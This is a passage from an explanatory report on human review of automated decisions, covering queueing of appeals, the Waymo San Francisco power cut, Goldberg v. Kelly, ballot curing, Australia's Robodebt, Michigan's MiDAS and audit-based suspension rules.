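Combining a person with a model also does not guarantee the strengths of both. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* summarizes later research, including a meta-analysis and a 2026 trial. The meta-analysis found that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians without one on several measures, but the size of the benefit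 varied and there was a substantial risk that unfavorable results had gone unpublished. In the 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but the combination did not automatically beat the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and a harm in its title.

One reply is that an average error rate doesn't show who should decide an unfamiliar case. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers get 5% of both ordinary and unusual cases wrong. If they decided all 10,000 applications, they would make 500 errors, compared with the model's 374. But on the 200 unusual applications, they would make 10 errors, while the model makes 80. Sending only those 200 to the reviewers would reduce total errors from 374 to 304.

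This reply depends on reviewers being as good at unusual cases as at ordinary ones. The wildlife experiment casts doubt on this, since people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. A blurred animal is hard for anyone to see, and if a case is unfamiliar to the model because the evidence is poor, a person with the same evidence may do no better. The office should test this before assuming that fallback helps.

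A stronger reply is that a reviewer can gather new facts. The caseworker who telephones the woman with the joint account will get information the model didn't have, so he doesn't need better judgment than the model. He loses this advantage if the office limits him to the file. AI systems can gather facts too. MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests, and a benefits office could have a language model interview applicants.

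The third reply is that someone must answer for the result. An applicant who loses her income can reasonably expect a person to give reasons, hear her objections and accept responsibility for a mistake, even if software would make fewer mistakes. That doesn't mean a junior caseworker should decide the case again. A caseworker with no power to change the result would only take the blame for it. The head of the agency could answer for the system as a whole, which is closer to what Green proposes.

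These replies justify human review when the reviewer can get information the software lacks, or when the law or the seriousness of the decision calls for a responsible person. They don't justify asking a tired generalist to overrule a better diagnosis based on the same facts.

### Review by a second AI

If software can outperform people, perhaps a second AI system should do the review. It could read every file in full at any hour, and managers could not rush it by threatening dismissal.

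The main difficulty is that two systems can make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model makes 374 errors, and the office buys a second, equally accurate model that repeats 299 of them (80%). If the office replaced the first model's decisions with the second's, it would still make 374 errors, although some would be about different people.

The second model is much more useful if the office sends the cases where the two models disagree to human reviewers. Each model makes 75 errors that the other does not, so they would disagree in 150 cases. Reviewers who were always right would correct 75 of the first model's errors in those 150 reviews, or one for every two files. With the novelty check and confidence scores, they corrected 132 errors in 500 reviews, or about one for every four files. The office could use both methods and still have time for other cases.

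This comparison would not reveal the 299 shared errors. The 80% figure is only an assumption, but Kelly and colleagues' tests showed that different models can fail on the same question, and models that read the same form lack the same facts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* also warns that when AI agents run a business process, an early error may pass into later steps of execution, evaluation and planning.

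An AI reviewer should therefore have different evidence from the first system. It could receive the original payslips instead of the count, or ask the applicant whether the form misrepresents her finances. The office could test it with the same seeded cases as its human reviewers, and it might well score higher than they do.

A second AI can't provide the human intervention that the GDPR and similar laws require, and an applicant who disputes its answer would still need a person with the power to decide. The AI would be more useful investigating cases for that person. Before the office closed, it could call everyone refused that day and have their answers ready for when a caseworker opened the file.

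## How soon review must come, and what happens meanwhile

A review is timely if it ends before the harm from a wrong decision becomes hard to reverse. If a caseworker restores an applicant's payments only after her landlord has evicted her, for example, the review came too late. Some decisions therefore need much faster review than others.

When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, or an electronic lock shuts someone out at night, a person has to respond within seconds or minutes. Reviews of decisions about medical treatment, wages and votes can usually take days, but must come before an illness worsens, a bill falls due or officials finalize the count. Reviews of decisions about benefits and jobs can often take weeks, because back pay can repair much of the damage for someone who has savings or can borrow. An applicant who has no savings and can't borrow needs a faster review of the same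 refusal.

The office has to count the whole time from refusal to payment. Suppose the woman with the joint account has 30 days before her rent is due. The notice takes 5 days to arrive, she needs 12 days to get a letter from a lawyer, and a payment takes 3 days to reach her. That leaves 10 days for the review. If the office promised an answer within two weeks, as EU law requires of work platforms, it could keep its promise and the payment could still arrive four days after her rent was due.

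### Review as a queue

How long cases wait depends mainly on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single server, such as one clerk at a counter. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are numbers of cases per month. Treating the benefits office's whole team as one fast server gives a rough idea of its waiting times. The team can review 600 cases a month.

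| Cases arriving per month | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Cases open at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83% | 0.01 month (7 hours) | 5 |
| 550 | 92% | 0.02 month (14 hours) | 11 |
| 590 | 98% | 0.1 month (3 days) | 59 |
| 599 | 99.8% | 1 month | 599 |

Going from 500 cases a month to 590 adds 18% to the work but makes the average wait ten times as long. A manager might be pleased that the team is busy 98% of the time without realizing that this causes the long waits. In this model, one case in 20 takes more than three times the average, so with 590 cases a month, about 30 people each month would wait more than nine days.

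The office planned to do 600 reviews a month, 500 for cases from the software and 100 for appeals and audits. That would use the team's entire capacity, so the team could not reliably catch up after a busy week. The plan can work only if caseworkers postpone audits whenever applicants are waiting.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and a backlog builds. If 900 cases arrive in one month, the team finishes 600 and leaves 300. Once arrivals fall back to 500 a month, the team can review 100 backlogged cases a month, so clearing the backlog takes three months. If arrivals settled at 590 instead, clearing it would take two and a half years.

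### Why unfamiliar cases arrive together

Chance alone would almost never produce a month with 900 cases. If each of 10,000 applicants independently had a 5% chance of needing review, the monthly total would average 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. A total of 900 would be 18 standard deviations above the average.

But unfamiliar cases often have a common cause, so demand for review can peak when the model is least reliable. Suppose a factory closes and 500 of its former workers apply for income support in the same month, all with a kind of severance payment that is new to the model. The office now has 700 unusual applications instead of 200. If the novelty check still picks out 80% of them, reviewers get those 560 plus the usual 340 ordinary cases, for a total of 900.

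The office could prevent a backlog by capping reviews at 500 a month. The software would then decide the other 400 doubtful cases itself, and applicants would get more wrong decisions instead of longer waits.

### The San Francisco power cut

A surge like this stopped Waymo driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

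According to Waymo's (2026) filing with state regulators, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled taxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars. The number of stops is also a poor measure of the backlog, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion.

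*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Stopped cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, once for 41 minutes.

The backup for the remote employees, Waymo's hotline for first responders, failed too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since they received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

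Suspending the service did not end the problem quickly. The city received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars, up from six the previous Saturday, and most came between 6 and 8 p.m. SFMTA says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and it believes its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

The queue formula assumes that a backlog doesn't create new cases, but in San Francisco it may have done so. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research center, some of the taxis were blocking others. Remote employees who handle each car separately may struggle to clear a jam in which one particular car has to move first. A benefits office has a milder version of this problem when applicants who have heard nothing call to ask why, taking up time that caseworkers could spend on reviews.

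Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former federal road safety adviser, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "California loses power all the time." Both have a point, because the cars could handle a traffic light without power, but Waymo wasn't ready for so many of them to request confirmation at once. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Once there was a long queue, waiting for a person to respond was no longer the cautious choice, because the waiting cars blocked the road.

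Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote employees were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, the staff could give each one an average of at most 84 seconds per hour.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. In April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Some provisions take effect later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

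On July 4, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An alert for dark traffic lights does not address a crowd leaving a fireworks show. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that manual overrides for public safety workers "did not work as designed".

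In August, state regulators nevertheless let Waymo expand in Northern and Southern California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that commission staff had asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during disruptions, and judged that its answer addressed the question. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the power cut, but the staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

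### What the person has in the meantime

Even a fast review takes time, so the office must decide what the applicant has while she waits. There are four main choices for this interim state.

| Interim state | Example | If the person was entitled | If the person was not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Election officials set a ballot aside, uncounted | She loses her vote if the review ends too late | No harm beyond the cost of the review |
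| Provisional approval | The office starts paying a new applicant | She loses nothing | The office may not get its money back |
| Continued benefits | The office keeps paying someone it wants to cut off | She loses nothing | The office pays for longer than it should |
| Denial pending review | A patient goes without treatment | She bears all the harm of the wait | The insurer avoids a cost it didn't owe |

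The effect of a pause depends on what the person already has. Someone whose benefits were about to be stopped keeps receiving them during the pause, but a new applicant receives nothing, just as if the application had been refused.

The office can choose by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the chance that the person is entitled to the money, H the harm from wrongly withholding it until the review ends, and G the loss from wrongly paying it. The office should pay during the review if

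q × H > (1 − q) × G

which is the same as

q > G / (G + H)

The costs assumed for Chow's rule were $2,000 for wrongly withholding money and $500 for wrongly paying it. At those costs, applicants should be paid while they wait if their chance of being entitled is above 500 / 2,500, or 20%. An applicant with a 25% chance should therefore get money while she waits.

The answer depends on the length of the wait. If those costs are for a month, a one-week review might cost the office $125 in wrong payments and an eligible applicant only $100, because she can put off a bill or borrow for groceries. The threshold is then 125 / 225, or 56%. The cost of wrong payments grows steadily, but the harm from having no money tends to grow faster as unpaid rent builds up. A slow office should therefore pay more people provisionally than a fast one.

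The office shouldn't simply take q from the model, because the model's confidence is least reliable for unusual applicants. The office could use the share of similar cases that reviewers have approved. It should also expect some people to appeal just to collect the interim payments, which would lower q. Faster reviews reduce that incentive, since an unfounded appeal then yields only a few days of payments.

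### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

US constitutional law protects some people's income while they wait for a review. In the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how officials stopped their welfare payments. A recipient could object in writing within seven days of a warning letter, and a senior official would review the file. The recipient could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped, and got the missing money back if he won.

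The court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Back pay wasn't enough, because an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to spend his days finding food is less able to fight the decision. What happens during the wait can therefore affect who wins an appeal, as well as how much people suffer before it ends.

The hearing can be less formal than a trial, but the recipient must be told the reasons for the proposed cut, be able to speak and question witnesses, and have an impartial decision maker who took no part in the original decision. The court thought written objections were unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help.

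Officials had argued that most people accept a termination, so stopping the money first saves payments and hearings. The court accepted that its rule would cost more and that the state would probably never recover wrong payments. But it said the state could limit the expense by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. If a recipient gets $1,000 a month and half of those who ask for a hearing turn out to be ineligible, continued payments waste an average of $50 per case when hearings take three days and $1,500 when they take three months. New York's rules required the later hearings to be held within 10 working days and decided within 12 more, but the court noted a concession that officials did not keep to these limits.

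In dissent, Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, including some who had committed fraud, and that judges were making a choice that belonged to legislators. The ruling could also hurt other poor people, because an agency that finds it hard to stop payments may become slower to start them.

*Goldberg* wouldn't help the woman with the joint account if she had never received benefits, because it covered only people already receiving them. In 1976, the court also declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits. Agencies have sometimes imposed losses before people could object. The White House describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with small discrepancies in their files. They had wages withheld and tax refunds seized without a chance to explain themselves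 or have a person review the case.

### Mismatched signatures on ballots

Election officials have to certify a result, so they can't extend a review indefinitely. Ballot curing, which lets a voter fix a signature problem, therefore has a fixed deadline. Officials hold the ballot until then and reject it if the voter hasn't fixed the problem. As of 2024, 33 states required officials to offer ballot curing, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot curing rules by state, 2024*.

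In the 2024 general election, officials rejected 584,463 of the almost 48 million mail-in ballots cast, or 1.2%. Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024* attributes 40.7% of the rejections, or about 238,000 ballots, to mismatched signatures. According to Ballotpedia's *Cure period for absentee and mail-in ballots*, 585,457 ballots entered a correction process. Voters corrected 54.3% of them, though not every state with such a process reported figures.

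We can't use these totals to judge how accurate signature software is. Fortune (2024) points out that people check the signatures in some places and machines check them in others.

Giving voters a chance to correct their ballots seems to help. Votebeat's *Study finds that ballot curing helps more mail ballots get counted* (2026) reports on University of Pennsylvania research into Pennsylvania's 2024 election. Voters who heard about an error before the election and had a chance to fix it were much more likely to have their votes counted.

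Even so, many voters miss the deadline. In Washington State, officials challenged the signatures on 373,868 of nearly 24 million ballots between 2020 and 2024, or 1.6%, according to the University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026). They rejected 274,278 ballots, or 1.1%, because the voter hadn't corrected the signature or the ballot had arrived late, according to the university's *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (2026).

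A correction period can also widen the relative gap between groups. In Orange County in 2024, officials challenged 5.9% of mail-in ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 and 0.8% from voters aged 65 and over, according to figures published by the California Senate. The younger voters corrected 41% of their challenged ballots and the older voters 62%, so about 3.5% of the younger group's ballots and 0.3% of the older group's remained uncorrected. Younger voters were about 7 times as likely as older voters to have a ballot challenged, but 11 times as likely to have one remain uncorrected.

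Some voters may decide that the correction isn't worth the trouble. A truck driver on Maui told Fortune that he fought traffic and hunted for parking to sign a statement at the county office. He said he probably wouldn't have bothered if a local race hadn't been so close.

A benefits office could also set a fixed deadline for deciding appeals, such as 10 days. If it missed the deadline, it would pay the applicant until it reached a decision. The office would then bear the cost of its own delays, but managers might push reviewers to reject appeals just before the deadline.

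### Spare staff, triage and slowing the system down

Spare reviewers are mostly worth the money in ordinary months, though managers may object that they cost too much. Suppose the benefits office gets 590 cases a month and a review costs $50. Adding capacity for 50 more reviews would cost $2,500 a month and cut the average wait from three days to half a day. Across 590 people, that saves a total of 49 months of waiting, at about $51 for each month saved.

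The objection is much stronger for rare surges. Permanent staff for 900 cases a month would cost another $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, and would usually have too little to do. A reserve would be cheaper. If the office trained people in other departments to do 150 reviews a month when needed, they would halve the backlog to 150 in the surge month, then help the regular team clear the rest in about 18 days instead of three months. Their 240 reviews would cost $12,000, plus their training and the work they left undone elsewhere.

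A reserve has to practice. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with public agencies. The benefits office could run a drill using made-up cases from an imaginary factory closure.

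Triage means taking cases in order of urgency instead of order of arrival. With a backlog of 300 and a capacity of 600 a month, the last person in line waits about 15 days. If 60 of the 300 face eviction within a week and go first, the office can finish their cases in three days. The others wait up to three days longer. Triage doesn't increase capacity, so if urgent cases keep arriving, a less urgent one might never reach the front. The office should therefore also set a maximum wait. Insurers already use a simple form of triage when they give urgent requests a shorter deadline than standard ones.

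The office should base the order of review on facts that applicants can supply, such as the date on an eviction notice. If the same model also predicted urgency, it could misjudge the same people again. Caseworkers can also share part of the work when cases have a common cause. One caseworker could find out how the law treats the factory's severance payment, and the rest of the team could use the answer for all 500 former workers.

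An organization can also slow the automated system when reviewers fall behind. At 500 cases a month, the team gets about 25 each working day, and random variation would rarely take that above 35. A month with 900 cases would bring about 45 a day, so the office could notice the surge on the first day. It could decide in advance that the software must stop issuing refusals of the affected kind whenever more than 100 cases are waiting. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and its new alert should let it react sooner.

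Regulators can also force a company to scale back an automated system. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

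Slowing down hurts the people who rely on the system. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars away from major events might work for a while but couldn't be a permanent answer, because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to get to work. A benefits office can be more selective than a taxi company. It can hold back the software's refusals, let its approvals go through, and make provisional payments to waiting applicants who are likely enough to qualify.

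## Carrying out the correction and fixing its cause

Suppose the applicant with 156 payslips wins her appeal. A caseworker adds up her earnings, finds that she qualifies and records the new decision in the appeal file. A month later, she could still be without money because the payment system uses the original decision, not the appeal file. The office had also already sent the refusal to the housing agency, which cut her rent subsidy. At the next monthly check, the software counts her payslips and refuses her again.

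A full correction takes five steps:

1. Enter the new decision in the system that makes the payments.
2. Send it to every database and organization that received the old one.
3. Return what she lost, including missed payments, penalties, fees and seized tax refunds.
4. Mark her case so that the software can't refuse her again on the same ground.
5. Look for other people whom the same fault has harmed.

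The White House asked for most of this under its "effective" requirement. It wanted safeguards against the same error in future decisions, but didn't ask organizations to search their past decisions for it.

A new decision may not reach every system that holds a copy of the old one. If five other systems hold the refusal, and each has a 95% chance of receiving the update, only about 77% of successful applicants will have a correct record everywhere. The office therefore has to keep a list of who received each decision and ask them to confirm the change. Article 19 of the GDPR requires organizations that correct someone's data to notify everyone they disclosed it to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

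The office could mark the case by recording that the applicant's payslip count is misleading and sending any later refusal to a person. A permanent block on refusals would still protect her after she found a well-paid job.

Looking for other people affected by the same error can do more good than the appeal itself. If the software refuses 10 people a month because they have several small jobs, it will have refused 240 in two years. At the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, only about 28 of them would appeal. Checking all 240 would take 40% of the review team's capacity for one month. This could delay new cases, but managers could spread the work over several months or have software add up the earnings.

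### Robodebt's arithmetic

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal objected to the same fault in hundreds of cases, but the government kept repeating it. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2020 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had reported less income than they earned.

Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services used software that divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

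Take a woman who earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, at $2,000 each, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The software calculates

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000

and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200 a fortnight. Her supposed debt is then

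13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200

The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $5,720. She owes nothing.

Checking the annual figure with her employer would only confirm it, because the figure is correct and the mistake is in the timing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who really did earn $1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for casual workers, students and anyone else with irregular income. These people are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

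Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked employers for details. Robodebt left it to recipients to disprove the department's figures, for income going as far back as 2010–11. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old.

Officials had good reason to expect errors. In a 2014 test, just over 95% of the debts they calculated by averaging differed from those they calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which covers the 2023 findings of a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry). That year, government lawyers also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

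### Rulings that changed one case at a time

Recipients could challenge a debt at the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt. He also directed the department to recalculate the recipient's debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, but the department kept averaging other people's income.

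It could do this partly because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so the next recipient couldn't cite Carney's ruling. The department also didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal members who heard later cases. An appeal would probably have led to a published decision. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against challenging another ruling warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

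The department's justification for its position, that tribunal members disagreed, was weak. Averaging can be legitimate when other evidence shows that someone's income was steady, so accepting it in 114 particular cases didn't make it a lawful basis for every debt. The department had also passed up the appeals that could have settled the question.

The official in charge of appeals admitted to the royal commission that she had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Nobody could have read all of the roughly 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, but the department had picked this one out. It appeared in a summary that she sent to the department's chief lawyer in May 2017.

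Outside oversight also failed. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme met legal requirements, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but it didn't refer her for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

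The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling. By then, two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised the government that averaging was unlawful. The royal commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on this failure.

A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems and publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. A special panel can also take a test case and require the agency to appear. Kyrou, then the old tribunal's president, believes that these powers would have exposed Robodebt's legal problem in 2017. This seems plausible, because secrecy did much to protect the scheme. However, a warning to a minister doesn't stop a program, and many of the officials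 who kept Robodebt going had already received warnings.

### What the refunds left out

Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. The government promised to cancel the debts based on averaging and return the money, but a refund doesn't compensate people for the consequences of having gone without that money. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

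The scheme also cost more than it saved. The Attorney-General's Department reports the commission's estimates that the government expected to save A$4.8 billion, but saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million. Lawsuits then added to the cost, which SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts at more than A$2.4 billion in total. The class action settlement was approved in June 2026, six years after the scheme closed.

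Even compensation can cause a new error, because benefits software may treat the payout as income and cut the recipient's payments or create another debt. About 125,000 robodebt victims were due compensation, and the government promised a law to exempt it from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the law in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

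### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan also took years to compensate people for automated fraud accusations. In October 2013, its unemployment agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), the system in the White House's example of people whose tax refunds were seized over small discrepancies. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue fraud findings without anyone reviewing them.

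Government Technology reports that the agency acknowledged the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while running on its own. The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had some involvement. Bridge Michigan later reported that 40,000 people had been flagged despite having valid claims.

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from a later review by the state, according to Cwiek (2016), and not from the audit that many people associate with it, the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). The agency's director, Dale (2023), repeated the figure in a letter to the state auditor.

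Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the audit's figure that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, and calls this a "92% error rate". In cases that didn't involve fraud, judges sided with the agency 21% of the time, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). As in Medicare, the people who appealed weren't a random sample, so the 8% alone couldn't show how often the system was wrong. The later review suggests that the error rate among appeals was nonetheless close to the overall rate in this case.

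Open Minds reports that the state auditor found the 2014 notices inadequate, which prevented timely appeals. People who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked above 26,000 in April 2015.

The state also had a financial interest in the penalties. A fund of mostly fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Holding disputed penalties in a separate account until the time for appeals has passed would be safer, because the agency could return the money and would have no reason to prefer that people not ask for it.

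Victims brought a class action in 2015, and the state settled it for $20 million in fall 2022. That is about $500 for each of the 40,000 people flagged, although not all of them received a share. The agency had meanwhile ordered a $78 million replacement for MiDAS.

### Learning from reviewed cases

A successful appeal is a good way to find a fault in the system. Once a caseworker understands why the applicant with 156 payslips was refused, the office can give the model total earnings instead of the number of payslips. Just adding her corrected case to 50,000 training examples would barely change the model.

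Retraining the model on all the reviewed decisions is a problem because the office has corrected answers only for people who got a review. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 people who have a charity to help them appeal and 1,000 who have no help. In each group, 100 refusals are wrong, and reviewers always decide correctly.

| | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 100 |
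| Wrong refusals appealed | 30 | 3 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 45 | 9 |
| Error rate among appeals | 40% | 25% |
| Error rate if the office assumes every other refusal was right | 3% | 0.3% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

A model trained only on the appeals would learn to pay too many people in both groups, while one trained on all 2,000 cases, with every unappealed refusal marked as correct, would learn to pay too few. The second model would also treat people without help as much less likely to qualify, although the groups are equally deserving. The office would then refuse more of them, few would appeal, and the next round of training would reinforce the mistake.

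Random audits of the refusals that nobody appealed repair this. If the office audits one in 20, it will check about 49 of the 988 unappealed refusals in the group without help and should find about 5 errors. Each audited case represents 20, so the estimated number of wrong refusals is

3 + (20 × 5) = 103

which is close to the true 100. In training, the office should likewise give each audited case 20 times the weight of an appealed one. With so few audits the estimate will vary a good deal from month to month, so the office should combine several months before it retrains.

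The office also has to record why each decision changed. A reviewer may have corrected a mistake by the software, received a new document or interpreted an unclear rule differently. Only the first should count as a software error. If a new document shows who controls a joint account, the model will learn nothing useful from the corrected answer unless it also receives that fact.

Every corrected case can also serve as a permanent test. Before the office releases a new version of the software, it can rerun these cases and check that none of the errors has returned.

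### What to publish

The White House wanted organizations to publish the number and type of requests for human review, and to include repeated requests. A fuller set of measures for the benefits office would be:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Requests | Appeals, opt-outs and cases the software passes on, with repeat requests shown separately |
| Waiting time | The average and the longest wait, including cases still open |
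| Time to correct | Days from the new decision until the money arrives and every linked record changes |
| Overturn rate by group | The share of appeals that succeed, next to the appeal rate and the audited error rate |
| Repeat errors | People refused again on a ground that a reviewer has already rejected |
| Suspension level | The error rate at which automated refusals stop, and each time the office has reached it |

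Leaving out open cases can hide the worst delays. If the office closes 599 cases within 10 days and leaves one open for 200 days, the longest wait among closed cases is at most 10 days.

Comparing groups by overturn rate alone can also mislead. In the example of the two groups, the software makes the same number of errors in both, but far fewer of those errors are corrected for people without help. Because appeals succeed more often for people with help, a reader who sees only the overturn rates might conclude that the software treats them worse.

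Existing disclosures cover parts of this list. Large US health insurers publish their denial and overturn rates, and online platforms in the EU report appeals and reversals. In Australia, the new tribunal's annual report to Parliament must summarize what its leaders did to identify systemic problems and report them to the government.

### When to suspend the software

An office should decide in advance what error rate would make it suspend automated decisions, because managers who have promised savings will find reasons to continue. Suppose the benefits office audits 50 randomly chosen refusals a month and normally expects 2.5% to be wrong. It could suspend automated refusals whenever an audit finds five or more errors.

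| True error rate | Chance that one month's audit triggers suspension |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

At the normal error rate, the office would suspend by mistake about once in ten years. If the error rate rose to 10%, it would have an 81% chance of noticing within two months. A larger audit would detect the rise sooner but require more reviews.

A less sensitive alarm would have caught the errors in both Robodebt and MiDAS, but neither government was obliged to act on one. If 93% of fraud findings are wrong, an audit of 50 will turn up about 46 errors. In Australia, officials had their 95% figure before the scheme began. A difference between two calculations doesn't show how large each error was, but it was enough reason to stop and find out.

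For that reason, someone who doesn't depend on the program's savings should be able to enforce the limit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also said that the benefits agency should generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it.

A ruling that the method is unlawful should also trigger a suspension, whatever the error rate. One mistaken ruling could then halt a lawful program, but the office can limit the damage by suspending only new debts and refusals while a higher tribunal quickly hears a test case. For debts several years old, a few more months' delay would cost the government little.

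Michigan has gone further than a temporary suspension. In August 2015, its agency stopped letting software issue fraud findings and assigned them all to trained staff, who contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Cwiek reports that the legislature approved a bill the following year to put the change into law.

An office that plans to restart its software also needs a rule for when it can do so. When Robodebt resumed in 2017, the department had changed parts of the process but was still averaging people's income. The benefits office could require its staff to fix the fault, rerun the cases that revealed it and pass two monthly audits before the software refuses anyone again.

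## People with disabilities who do not fit automated assessments

A monthly audit that can catch a fault affecting one refusal in ten will almost never catch one that affects a single applicant, such as a man whose speech most strangers can't follow, or a woman whose illness lets her work on Monday and keeps her in bed on Wednesday. Many people with disabilities are in this position, so they depend on human fallback more than most people do.

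### Why disability is hard to balance

When a model does badly on a large group, developers can often improve it by labeling who belongs to the group, collecting more examples and testing until the gap closes. This approach works poorly for disability, which takes many forms, most of them rare.

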